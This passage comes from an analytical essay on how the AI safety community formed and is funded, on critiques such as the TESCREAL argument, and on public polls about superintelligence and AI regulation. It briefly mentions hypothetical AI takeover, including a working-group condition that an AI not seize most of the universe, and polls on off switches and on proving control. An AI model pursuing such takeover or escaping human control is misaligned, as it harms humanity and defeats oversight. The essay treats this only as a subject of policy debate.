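The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil much better than Good, who did not promise people new bodies. It also cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Descriptions of nuclear war include prophets, a sudden end and a remnant of survivors too, but nuclear warheads are real. The comparison can suggest where to look for wishful thinking. For instance, if forecasters long for the machine to save them, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

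In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for that pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find it. Many of the predictions did put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, so both were insiders, but anyone can repeat their test on newer predictions.

### How the community sustains itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study what sustains the community that grew out of this history. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They qualitatively analyze four of its activities: online forums together with career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

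The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. Moved by the discussions there, the student decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members have posted. Arguments on the forums persuade readers, career advisers help those readers apply for jobs, and those who are hired produce research and forecasts that forum members then discuss. Because members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their views keep reaching the people who make decisions about AI.

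Money speeds this up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving, so it evidently does not depend on any single donor.

The prizes are harder to interpret. In September 2022 the same fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A closed sect would be unlikely to pay people to prove it wrong. But the fund chose the questions and the judges, and a prize like this can change a community's estimates without changing which questions it considers important. An essay arguing that AGI was the wrong thing to ask about would have fitted the competition poorly.

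Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. They avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. Forum posts can appear within days, while an academic journal might take a year. But a journal editor can send a paper to a reviewer who dislikes its whole approach, whereas forum readers mostly choose what they read.

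Members of the AI safety community know that they influence one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety researchers from March 2023 to February 2024 and asked what big mistakes their community had made. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. This precaution makes sense in a field where several people may hold the same forecast because they read the same post.

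The main weakness of the study by Ahmed and colleagues is its lack of a comparison group. They deliberately leave out the AI ethics community, which concentrates on harms that AI systems cause today. That community has its own conferences, fellowships and foundations, as do economics and climate science. Without comparing AI safety with these fields, nobody can tell whether it reinforces its members' beliefs unusually strongly or works like other research fields. Researchers could compare how often each field cites outside critics and how often its leading members change their minds in print.

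### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres make a much more hostile case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better and form more accurate beliefs. Their community centers on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

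Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, says that Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of the money, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has six steps:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. They moved from improving the human stock by selective breeding to the hope of going beyond humanity altogether.
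2. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share many members with it, so all seven form one bundle.
3. People in the bundle expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction. They also prize intelligence, and many keep the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists.
4. Some of them are billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and this money and these beliefs drive the race to build AGI.
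5. The race harms people now. Nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, and building one consumes great amounts of energy and data. Companies meanwhile escape blame by presenting themselves as guardians against extinction.
6. Engineers should therefore build well-defined systems for particular purposes.

The first step has good historical support. Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres discovered an old message to the Extropian list in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for using a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. Evidence like this helps in judging whom governments should trust with decisions about the human future, but it has no bearing on whether better software will speed up the search for still better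 software.

The TESCREAL bundle is looser than the acronym suggests. In Truthdig, Torres first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one. The second definition would include someone who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong. A critic who uses the broad definition to show how large the movement is, and the narrow one to show how extreme its beliefs are, attributes the beliefs of the smaller group to the larger one.

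Brennan makes a similar charge of guilt by association in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, Brennan points out, but Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Brennan still finds the concept useful for explaining an odd feature of Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will help determine the whole future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Most people outside their circles would question both assumptions.

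Gebru and Torres anticipated the charge. They say that these ideologies drive the race even though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them. Torres adds that the most influential figures often hold the most radical views. This answer is reasonable, because a few founders and funders can set the direction for thousands of engineers who have never heard of cosmism. But the argument then depends on the fourth step, the claim that the ideology caused the race.

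The claim that ideology helps drive the race to build AGI is hard to establish, because profit would explain much of the same behaviour. Torres accepts that profit motivates Microsoft and Google but calls the ideologies the other part of the explanation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, instead defines it as machines that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Meta, which has weaker ties to the movement, set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025 with no founding myth about saving humanity. This suggests that rivalry and money could now sustain the race without the ideology, though the ideology may still explain why the race began when it did.

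The fifth step contains the part of the argument that matters most for regulators, and it does not depend on the history. If a company sells one system for medical advice, coding and companionship, a regulator has to decide which failures to test for, and that is equally difficult whether or not the founders had any contact with transhumanists.

### Whether concern about extinction requires longtermism

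Torres objects on moral grounds that longtermists would sacrifice living people for enormous numbers of people who might one day exist. According to Torres, some longtermists regard the loss of these future people as a greater tragedy than the deaths of the eight billion now alive. A government that accepted this view could justify almost anything on the grounds that it slightly reduced the risk of extinction.

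Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that the practical disagreement is about facts. If AI might kill everyone within 30 years, people who care nothing for the far future also have reason to act. Reducing the chance of such a disaster from 5% to 4% would save, on average, 80 million of the people now alive. If the true chance is one in a billion, eliminating the risk would save eight of them on average, and only counting the vast future populations could make it a leading priority.

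The importance of longtermism depends on the size of the risk. Critics are right to distrust an argument that would recommend the same policy however small the risk. People who think the risk is several per cent are usually making an ordinary argument about danger, so critics have to dispute the estimate.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge respectively, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They wrote that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field, combining transhumanism, longtermism and the view that more happy lives always make a better world. These commitments shape the field's central definition. Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, so a peaceful civilisation that chose never to develop advanced technology could qualify. Most people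 would not call that choice a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

Cremer and Kemp, who did not dismiss the risks, wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from which futures are worth having, so that people with different values could use the results. They also wanted many more people to take part in decisions about risk, for example through citizens' assemblies. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing funding. If that fear is common, some disagreement in the field goes unpublished, and outsiders reading the literature would overestimate the consensus.

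### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that the belief that superintelligence is coming benefits the companies that build AI. In his account, their leaders warn of a terrible danger and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. Each leader then argues that their company must move fast, because otherwise a less careful rival would build superintelligence first. If the public also believes that the technology is inevitable, nobody asks whether companies should build it.

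O'Sullivan extends the argument to investment and universities. Investors tolerate losses from a company that might make humanity's last invention, and he notes that Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Universities that need funding set up AI safety centres, and young researchers follow the funding into research on superintelligence instead of present harms. Effective altruists have also taken jobs in government, and he reports that the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce included people with links to the movement.

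His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. The episode shows that investors and staff could overrule a board whose formal duty was to humanity, but not that the warnings were insincere. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of danger confers power, since the people with the money gained control.

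Parts of the essay go beyond its evidence. O'Sullivan calls the political effects of the narrative "very intentional", but he describes only incentives and results, which would be the same if executives sincerely believed the narrative. Internal documents could show intent, for instance if a company told investors that it did not expect superintelligence while telling legislators that it did. He also writes that von Neumann spoke of machines improving their own design, but Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, the source of that story, mentions only accelerating progress. This small error makes the idea of self-improving machines look like a product of Cold War strategy, when Good proposed it some years later.

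In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) also questions the charge of hype. He accepts that scepticism is natural when AI companies are about to sell shares at very high valuations. But he doubts that any company would choose to market its product by stressing how much damage it can do, and his impression is that many employees who warn about the risks are entirely sincere. His argument about marketing is less persuasive than his impression of the employees, because a warning that a product may transform civilisation also implies that the product works, and some investors will notice only that implication.

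O'Sullivan's most serious accusation is that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI does now. He describes algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer psychological harm from the material they review. These harms are real whatever happens to AI research. Experiments with the public can test whether talk of superintelligence reduces concern about them.

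### Who answers the surveys

Torres describes the worldview behind the AGI race as almost entirely the work of affluent white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. Surveys of the wider movement partly support this description. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in 2022, about two-thirds of the more than 3,500 respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. The United States and Britain were the most common countries of residence. LessWrong's users were more heavily male, at least in earlier years. Nearly nine in ten of the roughly 1,500 people who completed its 2014 user survey were male.

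These figures describe a group that is narrow compared with humanity, but the relevant comparison is often with AI researchers. Stanford University's AI Index has put women's share of new AI doctorates in North America at roughly a fifth, which is lower than their share of the effective altruists in the 2022 survey. If gender balance were a good reason to discount effective altruists' views on AI, it would be a better reason to discount those of AI researchers in general, including the sceptics.

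Surveys like these also miss many people. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists or LessWrong readers, so organisers advertise the questionnaire and count whoever replies. Frequent forum users are more likely to see it than people who left years ago, perhaps because they felt unwelcome. AI safety workers are also hard to count because it is unclear who qualifies. An engineer who protects a company's models from theft, for example, may do essential safety work without joining the community.

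The surveys also weight all respondents equally, so a student who attends a weekly discussion group counts as much as a donor who decides which institutes survive. Torres's claim concerns the few dozen people who shaped the movement, and a survey of thousands of followers cannot test it. A better study would list the people who control large grants, run the main organisations or advise governments, then record their backgrounds and how they reached those positions.

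Such a list would still leave out almost everyone AI affects. Warehouse workers, for example, don't appear in surveys of AI safety.

### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. It distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brennan notes that it funds both charities that help people now and work that aims to protect future generations. Tallinn is another important donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

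Open Philanthropy has funded many of the organisations that produce evidence about an intelligence explosion, including AI Impacts, Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Redwood Research. These organisations do not all reach the same conclusions, which is some evidence that the funder does not dictate them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI fairly late, and Redwood Research has publicly doubted Anthropic's productivity claims. But the funder may still determine which questions are studied, because a foundation that worries about AGI is more likely to fund a survey about when AGI will arrive than one about who should own it.

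Some philanthropists also invest in AI companies, and they can do so while sincerely fearing the technology. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's trading firm put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Gebru says she could no longer ignore effective altruists partly because Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from them.

Other companies now market recursive self-improvement itself. Conitzer lists Recursive, which promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", along with Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Their founders have an interest in persuading investors that recursive self-improvement is near and governments that it is safe, while a safety charity needs its donors to believe that it is near and dangerous. Both gain from short forecasts, which is a reason to treat agreement between them on dates with some care.

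The critics have funders too, though much smaller ones. Gebru, who says Google forced her out in 2020, started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later with about $3.7 million from backers including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. TIME describes two lines of work there, on the badly paid workers behind AI systems and on the ideologies of people trying to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Foundations that support work on inequality and labour have their own reasons to favour research that finds AI's main harms in those areas.

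On these figures, Buterin's gift was about 180 times as large as DAIR's starting funds, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was about 20 times as large as Buterin's gift. The comparison is rough, because the cryptocurrency could not all be sold at that price and Microsoft, as an investor, expects a return. The figures support the complaint that critics of the AGI race have had far less money than those who worry about extinction, but the companies have far more than either group.

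Money from the AI industry funds both sides of the lobbying over AI rules. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that announced more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Each side can truthfully accuse the other of taking industry money, so the source of the funding is weak evidence of which side's account of the technology is correct, although it helps to explain why both can afford to advertise.

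### Who speaks now

The people who take the idea seriously are no longer just the small circle of the 1990s. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, when it launched. Many of them presumably never read an Extropian mailing list. They also have more to lose than a philosopher does, since their salaries and shares depend on the companies whose speed is at issue.

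The 1,100 signatures are less informative about what employees think in general. The companies employ many thousands of people, and most did not sign. Some of them may disagree, fear for their careers, or dislike open letters. If some people signed because their friends did, the signatures are also weaker evidence than 1,100 separate judgements would be. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would show how widely they share the concern.

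Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. A resignation shows that a person believes a warning strongly enough to give up a job for it, but a sincere insider can still be wrong.

At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, Conitzer could sort people into industry staff, academics like himself and futurists. The academics avoided speculation because earlier overpromising had damaged their field's reputation. A young woman who sat down next to him began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. At an October 2026 meeting organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he found people much harder to sort.

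At that meeting Conitzer joined a working group that had to list conditions under which it would be sensible to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with proposals that ranged from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for the world. One condition was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke. He believes the proposals differed so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others machines that run factories and build more of themselves, and others minds whose ideas no human could follow.

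The disagreement is evidence that people who worry about an intelligence explosion do not all follow a single ideology, since a group with one shared doctrine should have found the task easier. The space probes, however, suggest that some of the old concerns have survived. Nurses and electricians would probably have produced a different spreadsheet, with more about hospitals and power supplies.

### What narrow origins can show

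Rejecting a claim because of who first made it is the genetic fallacy. Good's argument about machines that design machines would be just as strong or weak if someone else had written it. Its premises concern research, computing power and returns to effort, and people can check them without knowing his biography.

Who makes an argument matters when people rely on agreement instead of checking the argument itself. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will happen within 20 years, and then meets an expert who is convinced that it will. If such experts would be convinced 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, the official should raise the estimate to about 43%. Now suppose the official learns that the expert comes from a community that mainly attracts people who already believe the claim. Its members might be convinced 90% of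 the time if it is true and 80% if it is false, so the official should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

Learning about the selection removes most of the expert's influence. But it gives the official no reason to go below 20%, because a biased witness's claim that something happened is not evidence that it didn't. To go lower, the official would need evidence about AI itself, such as signs of strongly diminishing returns to research.

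Some researchers also reached conclusions that went against the views around them. Toby Ord helped found effective altruism and worked at Bostrom's institute, yet he wrote the proof that undermines the most literal mathematical case for a singularity. David Thorstad developed his objections while at another Oxford institute that effective altruist donors supported. METR's staff had not expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic. Findings that surprise the people who produce them deserve extra weight because wishful thinking cannot easily explain them.

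Bias is more likely in what a community leaves out. A forecast can be accurate about the speed of AI research and still come with a poor list of responses. People from mathematics and computer science tend to ask when a system will reach some level of ability, and they look for technical ways to control it. O'Sullivan describes alternatives that no growth model would have suggested: Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a collective resource, and unions that negotiate the right to audit the software that manages their members.

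The critics' backgrounds narrow their view as well. Researchers who study surveillance and low-paid data work are well placed to see those harms, but less likely to examine whether AI is shortening the time between successive models. A regulator that can revise its rules only every five years has to care about the current speed of AI research, but O'Sullivan writes as though that speed hardly matters to the politics.

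The two camps sometimes recommend similar measures. O'Sullivan would accept international limits on the most dangerous research and a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before release. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. A shared background cannot explain why people who distrust each other's motives arrive at the same proposal from different premises.

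## Polls and experiments with the wider public

Few of the people affected by AI have written about the singularity. Pollsters rarely ask about it by name, but they do ask whether AI is moving too fast, when machines will surpass people, and what governments should do. The results are a better guide to what people want than to what will happen, since someone can firmly want caution without having a view on whether AI will speed up AI research.

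### How the public differs from AI experts

The most careful comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

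| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
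| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about the benefits, but the two groups had nearly the same worries about weak regulation. A legislator who dismissed the public's view of regulation as uninformed would therefore have to dismiss the experts' view too. The public was less pessimistic than the experts about truck-driving jobs, with 33% of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

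The expert figures describe only the people who replied, because nobody has a complete list of AI experts. Of these, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still about three times the public's. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Field and colleagues found a similar divide in their interviews about automating AI research.

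Public attitudes seem to have worsened since then. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten US adults told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. According to Gallup (2026), this followed two years of improving attitudes, and young adults changed their minds the most. Jobs are a large part of the worry. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

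### Expecting superintelligence, fearing it and giving it priority

News reports often group different attitudes together as public concern about AI. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years may look forward to it, while someone who thinks it unlikely may still find the idea frightening. Both may worry more about losing their jobs or about a fraudster cloning a relative's voice.

In a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes towards digital minds, asked roughly 1,100 US adults when they expected AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence to arrive. The median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two. The institute did not define the terms, and the identical five-year forecasts suggest that many people did not distinguish between human-level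 AI and superintelligence.

Many people also expect advanced AI soon when pollsters explain the terms. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that included brief descriptions, in which 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% superhuman AI within five. Published AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave much later dates. The public's forecasts are weak evidence about the technology, but voters who expect superintelligence soon may be more willing to support laws about it.

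In the AIMS survey, 48% of respondents were concerned that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 52% were concerned about the possibility that it will end the human race. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The gap could just as easily reflect different samples or answer scales as a change in public opinion.

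Priorities are harder to measure, because pollsters usually let people call everything important. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

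Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long, whereas concern rises when messages describe lost work, strained relationships or poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. They work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to act, so their results show which messages are effective, not necessarily what people would want a government to deal with first.

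### The superintelligence statement and its poll

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who otherwise agree on little. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoğlu, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories,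 and the Future of Life Institute said the number had passed 15,000 by the evening of the launch.

This list of signatories is hard to reconcile with the idea that only believers in one Silicon Valley ideology want to restrict superintelligence. But like the AI employees' letter of July 2026, it doesn't show how common support for restrictions is. The signatories may also have interpreted the text in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

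The institute published its poll at almost the same time. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 US adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October, after a text message or through a panel. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The best-known result is that 64% wanted companies not to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5% wanted companies to move as quickly as possible.

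The 64% figure combines two groups. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 34% of the public would accept superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, which is the position closest to the statement, and 30% never wanted it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option as an opponent, including the 31% who chose neither that option nor either form of restraint.

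Respondents also rated reasons against developing advanced AI, and gave the highest ratings to extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power. These ratings do not show that respondents worry more about extinction than about fraud or privacy. Someone who considers fraud the most urgent AI problem today could still think extinction is the better reason to avoid building superintelligence.

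The institute had an interest in these results, because its statement made public support a condition for lifting the prohibition. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also donates to the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article. To its credit, the institute published the pollster's report and called for more studies by independent researchers.

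The main question in the institute's poll also made a cautious answer easy, since few people would choose superhuman AI before anyone had shown it was safe. Other pollsters have mentioned a disadvantage of waiting. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The preference for caution therefore doesn't depend on the institute's wording, although the Fox question didn't mention a prohibition.

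### Slowing, regulating and banning AI

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast.

| Poll of US adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | no figure |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% of respondents to a YouGov poll for *The Economist* thought AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*. By the October poll, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, but the share was about the same as in February. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share was lower in October, at about 65% compared with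 75% in February. Results from different pollsters do not form a reliable trend, but these give no sign that the industry's warnings changed many minds.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The answers also depend on how pollsters word the question. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the institute asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. The shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people must have agreed with whichever version they read. If the 37% were all firm opponents, support could be at most 63%, still a majority.

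The choice of alternatives can matter even more. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, recruited from online panels that anyone can join. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Campaigners and AI companies could therefore use the same survey to make opposite claims about whether most voters want a ban.

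Respondents also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the wording favored the standards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the other option left users responsible for illegal activity. When the institute presented federal testing for national-security risks as a single proposal, 59% supported it. A majority supported oversight in every version, but the size of that majority varied a great deal with the wording.

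About 86% of the same voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points or fewer on both statements. A much smaller share, 55%, supported coordinating standards with allies. This matters for pacing AI development because a country that slows down alone may worry about losing its lead.

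Polls differ on which age groups are most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 41% of those under 35. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people aged 60 or older. The two polls used different questions and recruitment methods, so neither age pattern is secure enough for a government to rely on.

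Support for bans may also reflect a general unease about strange technology. In the AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, but 72% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids and 71% a ban on AI-enhanced humans. Most respondents also opposed uploading human minds to computers. The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil hopes for is evidently even less popular than superintelligence. Respondents trusted the government less than companies, engineers or the AI systems, although only governments could enforce such bans. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) says that the institute ran the survey again in 2025, and that trust in government and industry helps predict which AI rules people support.

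### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The median across the countries was about a third, and in South Korea the share was 16%.

A 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos found an even wider contrast. In China and Indonesia, 83% and 80% of respondents respectively said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. However, Ipsos polls online, and it cautions that its respondents in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. People with good jobs and fast internet connections may also gain the most from AI.

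People's attitudes to everyday products are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. The Center for Long-term AI in Beijing ran a more relevant survey in April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Of the 566 people who answered online, about 27% supported the pause, while about 91% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in public services. In the AIMS survey of the same year, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause. The Chinese respondents were self-selected and may not be typical, but their answers are consistent with a public that wants AI regulated but doesn't want development paused. The survey is also better evidence of Chinese opinion than the impressions one professor shared with Field and colleagues.

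*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses questions well suited to comparing countries. It asks respondents how predictable the consequences of AI are for human society, and separately whether AI is an opportunity or a risk. The predictability question is close to Vinge's idea of a horizon, and it could identify people who think that AI will turn out well but that nobody can foresee how. The paper also asks whether respondents' own country should help solve global problems even if it loses some national sovereignty. Any binding agreement on pacing would probably require such a loss.

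Other surveys leave out many people who might see AI differently. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares AI practitioners with the public, but its questionnaire was only in English and its respondents were mainly European millennials. It did not reach rural communities with limited access to technology, and 30% of its public respondents worked in technology outside AI.

Even if translated, a questionnaire that asks only about the risks Americans discuss could miss the ones that people in poorer countries consider most serious. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to those countries. It gives the example of Kenya, which experienced misinformation campaigns even before large language models.

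### What people say after discussing it

Poll respondents may have thought about superintelligence for only a few seconds. Deliberative exercises give participants information, time and a chance to hear from one another. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to have a say in decisions about extreme risks, and several organisations have since tried similar methods for questions about AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs regular Global Dialogues with about a thousand people from some 70 countries. Participants answer questions online in their own words and vote on one another's answers, which shows where people from different countries agree. Many participants trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which is a problem for anyone who wants governments to limit AI with public support. Because taking part requires an internet connection, the dialogues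 miss people who have never used a chatbot.

In June 2023 the same organisation worked with OpenAI to ask roughly a thousand Americans which risks of AI mattered most to them. Among their leading concerns was relying too heavily on systems that people do not understand. This worry does not belong clearly to either camp, since it applies both to a hospital's scheduling software and to a laboratory that lets AI run its research.

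Smaller groups can discuss the issues in more depth. During the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who attended talks around the summit and questioned experts. Their recommendations included a global body for AI that gives citizens a voice, and training to help people work alongside AI. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends to discuss Europe's policy on AI.

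A group of 11 or 60 people could test how stable the poll results are, although it cannot represent a country precisely and the organisers choose the speakers. Its members could answer the Future of Life Institute's question, hear from a union official, a sceptic such as Thorstad, and someone who has measured AI research inside a company, and then answer again. If support for prohibition rose or fell sharply, politicians would have reason to treat the original 64% as a first reaction.

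### The distraction claim

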